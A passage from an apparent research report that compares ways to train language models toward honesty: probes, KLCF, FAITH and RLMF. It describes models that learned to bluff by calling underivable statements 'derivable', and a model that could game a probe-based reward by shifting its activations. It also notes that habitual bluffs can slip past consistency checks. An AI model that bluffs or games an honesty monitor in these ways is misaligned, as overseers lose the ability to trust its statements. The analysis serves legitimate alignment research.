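| After collapse | 1, 2 | 4, 5 |

In both rows, every underivable statement scores below every derivable one, so AUROC is 1. But all four scores in the second row are above zero, so the probe with its original cutoff would classify all four statements as derivable.

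The real models behaved much like this. The probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but with the original cutoff it labelled 55% to 98% of the underivable statements "derivable". In the runs where the model ended up honest, including those where it bluffed for a while and then recovered, the original cutoff was right 91% to 99.6% of the time.

Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the collapsed models still represent the truth, and the separation does show that training had not erased the information. Crude cues are unlikely to explain the separation, because the researchers made each underivable puzzle by changing one atom in one rule of a derivable puzzle, keeping the facts, number of rules and length the same. The separation also can't simply reflect the verdict the model is about to give, since that verdict was nearly always the same, but it could still reflect how strongly the model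 favors that verdict.

It is harder to say whether the models believe that these statements are underivable, because the answer depends on how belief is defined. With the original cutoff, the probe's results now mostly match the false answers, so one could argue that the models' beliefs changed. But their beliefs stayed the same if belief is defined by the ordering of the probe's scores. Bottman and Oblomkov prefer this second definition, which seems reasonable, but the probe's results can't show which one is right.

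A probe also can't show by itself that the model uses the information the probe finds. To test that, researchers would have to alter the activations along the probe's direction and check whether the verdict changes. This probe worked on artificial puzzles whose answers a program can calculate exactly, so a probe might not work for facts such as a painter's birth year, or for claims whose truth the researchers themselves don't know.

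Using a probe as the missing grader would mean rewarding a model whenever its statement matches the probe's reading. The model could then earn more reward by shifting its activations until the reading matched whatever it said, without its statements becoming more honest. The drifting scores are a reason to take this risk seriously, because they crossed the cutoff even though the reward did not depend on the probe.

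### A checklist of what the model knows

Other methods estimate what a model knows from what it writes. The checklist reward of Li and colleagues is part of KLCF, a framework that aims to make a model state the facts it already knows and no others.

The checklist stands in for that knowledge, which nobody can observe directly. It includes only claims that the base model made in at least one of eight sampled answers and that Wikipedia supports. Li and colleagues then remove duplicates and unimportant items, and train a second model on the base model's supported and refuted claims. During reinforcement learning, this second model scores every claim in an answer, so training needs no searches.

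KLCF treats the four cases somewhat differently from a plain truth reward. If the base model always writes 1871, which Wikipedia refutes, the claim stays off the checklist and the scoring model learns to treat it as false, so a sincere mistake still lowers the reward. A lucky bluff gains less, because a true claim that the base model never made adds nothing to the checklist score, although the scoring model may still rate it highly. Leaving out a checklist fact also lowers the reward, so KLCF encourages the model to be candid about what it knows, which rewarding precision alone doesn't do.

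A model can make a claim once without believing it. A claim that appears in only 10% of the base model's answers has a 57% chance of appearing at least once in eight independent samples. If the claim is true, it then counts as something the model knows.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that the base model's knowledge can be wrong and that training a model to stay within that knowledge could reinforce the mistakes. They intend the Wikipedia check to limit this. They call the result "an explicit trade-off between honesty and correctness". Elsewhere they use "factual honesty" for the share of claims that are true, which this report calls truthfulness.

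They also tested a method that relies on the model's own estimate of whether its claims are true. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B on LongFact.

| Training | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.685 | 0.614 | |
| Model's own estimate | 0.718 | 0.232 | 8.6% |
| KLCF | 0.704 | 0.776 | 94.6% |

The self-estimate made the model more precise but far less informative, probably because a model can most easily satisfy its own judgment by keeping only its safest claims. KLCF improved both measures. The gains were similar for a 32-billion-parameter model, whose recall on LongWiki rose from 0.664 to 0.812 while precision rose from 0.453 to 0.532. But all of these tests compare claims with outside evidence or a judge's preferences. They show that the models stated more true facts, but they don't measure whether a model believed what it stated.

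### FAITH's four knowledge states

FAITH, one of the five methods that Amatya and colleagues reproduced, makes the model's knowledge an explicit part of training. Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, have a model answer each training question six times, with a different worked example in each prompt. They then check whether any answer is right and whether all six mean the same thing. For the painter's birth year, the possible results are:

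| Six answers | Any right? | All the same? | FAITH's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1874" every time | Yes | Yes | Has knowledge, honest |
| "1874" twice, other years four times | Yes | No | Has knowledge, not honest |
| "1871" every time | No | Yes | No knowledge, honest |
| Several different wrong years | No | No | No knowledge, not honest |

The third row is the sincere mistake, which a truth reward treats like any other error. It is good that FAITH gives it a separate label, but FAITH uses "honest" to mean only consistent. A model that repeats the same lie six times would therefore get the label, while one that varies its guesses because it is unsure would not.

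The test for knowledge is also lenient. Dong and colleagues argue that six wrong answers are enough to rule out knowledge, because a model with a 50% chance of being right on each try would get all six wrong only 1.6% of the time. But a model with a 10% chance on each try would get at least one of six independent answers right 47% of the time, and FAITH would then count it as knowing the answer.

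The reward for an answer is

reward = correctness + state value

where correctness is 1 or 0 and the state value is +2, +1, −1 or −2. In the formula as Dong and colleagues write it, the state value depends on the question's label and not on the new answer, so "1871" and "1874" receive the same bonus. PPO compares each reward with a prediction made from the prompt, and the prompt includes the label, so most of the bonus should cancel out. What remains is close to the binary correctness reward, which favors the lucky bluff. The label could still help, because the model reads it before answering.

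Their measure of success, which they call truthfulness, is closer to honesty than their reward is. It is the share of questions that the model either knows and answers correctly or doesn't know and declines, so a lucky guess doesn't count. On three sets of questions similar to the training data, reinforcement learning raised truthfulness for Llama-3-8B from 44.5% to 45.7%. Precision, here the share of known questions answered correctly, rose from 72.3% to 73.8%.

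These gains are small, and they were smaller still in the reproduction by Amatya and colleagues. Over four test sets, reinforcement learning raised precision by 0.33 points on average, compared with 1.20 in the original, and the model never declined to answer a question. The supervised stage before it may explain the lack of refusals. That stage always uses the reference answer as the target, even when the prompt marks the question as outside the model's knowledge, so it in effect trains the model to guess when it should decline.

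### Rewarding accurate self-judgment

Liu and colleagues' method, RLMF (reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback), directly rewards faithful calibration. The model writes its confidence after each sentence, and training compares this with an estimate of its internal confidence, based on how often its sampled answers agree with the sentence. If about 60% of the samples support a sentence, the faithful confidence is about 60%, whether or not the sentence is true.

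Faithfulness alone would be a poor reward, because a model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample and states 100% confidence is perfectly faithful. Liu and colleagues therefore add terms for correctness, factual calibration and format.

The new part is a second judgment. After writing an answer, the model estimates how faithful its own confidences were, as a number between 0 and 1. The true figure is the share of sentences whose stated confidence lies within a set distance of the internal one. The accuracy of the self-judgment is

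Z = 1 − (estimated share − true share)²

If four of five confidences are faithful, the true share is 0.8. An estimate of 0.9 gives Z = 0.99, and an estimate of 0.2 gives Z = 0.64.

GRPO then compares the answers as usual, but when an answer's faithfulness score is above the group's average, the method multiplies the excess by 1 + Z. An excess of 0.10 becomes 0.199 with the good estimate and 0.164 with the bad one. Answers with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so accurate self-judgment can't offset low faithfulness.

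The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets, including some on mathematics and science. The faithfulness score runs from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). The Brier score in this table compares the model's internal confidence, rather than its stated confidence, with whether its answer was correct.

| Model | Training | Faithfulness | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
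| Llama-3.1-8B | Untrained | 0.60 | 31% | 0.33 |
| | Without self-judgment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.20 |
| | RLMF | 0.84 | 41% | 0.26 |
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 0.54 | 55% | 0.31 |
| | Without self-judgment | 0.51 | 59% | 0.26 |
| | RLMF | 0.83 | 57% | 0.19 |

After training, both models gave much more faithful confidences, even on tasks unlike the training questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such training, scored 0.61 and 0.70 when prompted to report their uncertainty.

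The self-judgment's contribution is less certain. The paper's headline gain of up to 63% over ordinary reinforcement learning comes from Qwen, for which ordinary training made faithfulness slightly worse. For Llama the gain was 9%, and the Brier score improved less than it did without the self-judgment. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, RLMF gave Llama better faithful calibration (how well it reports its internal confidence) but worse factual calibration (how well that confidence matches the truth).

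The choice of training questions mattered too. Liu and colleagues had each model rate many questions by how well its hedging would match its confidence, then trained it on those with the highest and lowest ratings. When they picked questions at random instead, Qwen still reached a faithfulness of 0.76. But its accuracy fell to 23%, less than half its level before training, so the correctness term evidently doesn't always protect accuracy.

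Models also reportedly became better at judging their own faithfulness during training. This may be less impressive than it sounds, because the self-judgment score, Z, can rise without any change in a model's estimates. A model that always estimates 1 has a Z of 0.75 when half of its confidences are faithful and 0.99 when nine tenths are.

In a second stage, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrites the answer, replacing the numbers with phrases such as "probably" that suit each sentence's confidence and the intended reader. Faithfulness was almost unchanged, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. On measures such as naturalness and helpfulness, human judges preferred the wording to that of an earlier method in at least 95% of comparisons.

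### When repeated samples all contain the same bluff

FAITH and RLMF both treat agreement between samples as evidence of what a model believes. The collapsed models in the logic puzzles show how this can go wrong. A thoroughly collapsed model calls nearly every underivable statement "derivable", so its samples agree. RLMF would estimate a high internal confidence and reward the model for stating it. FAITH would label the model as lacking knowledge but honest. Yet the probe could still separate most of the underivable statements from the derivable ones.

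An occasional bluff would show up as disagreement between samples, but a bluff that training has made habitual looks the same as a sincere belief. RLMF is more vulnerable to this than KLCF because it samples from the model as it trains, so a new habit changes both the answers and the estimate of internal confidence. KLCF builds its checklist from the base model before reinforcement learning, so a bluff learned during that training can't alter the checklist, though one the base model already had would affect it from the start.
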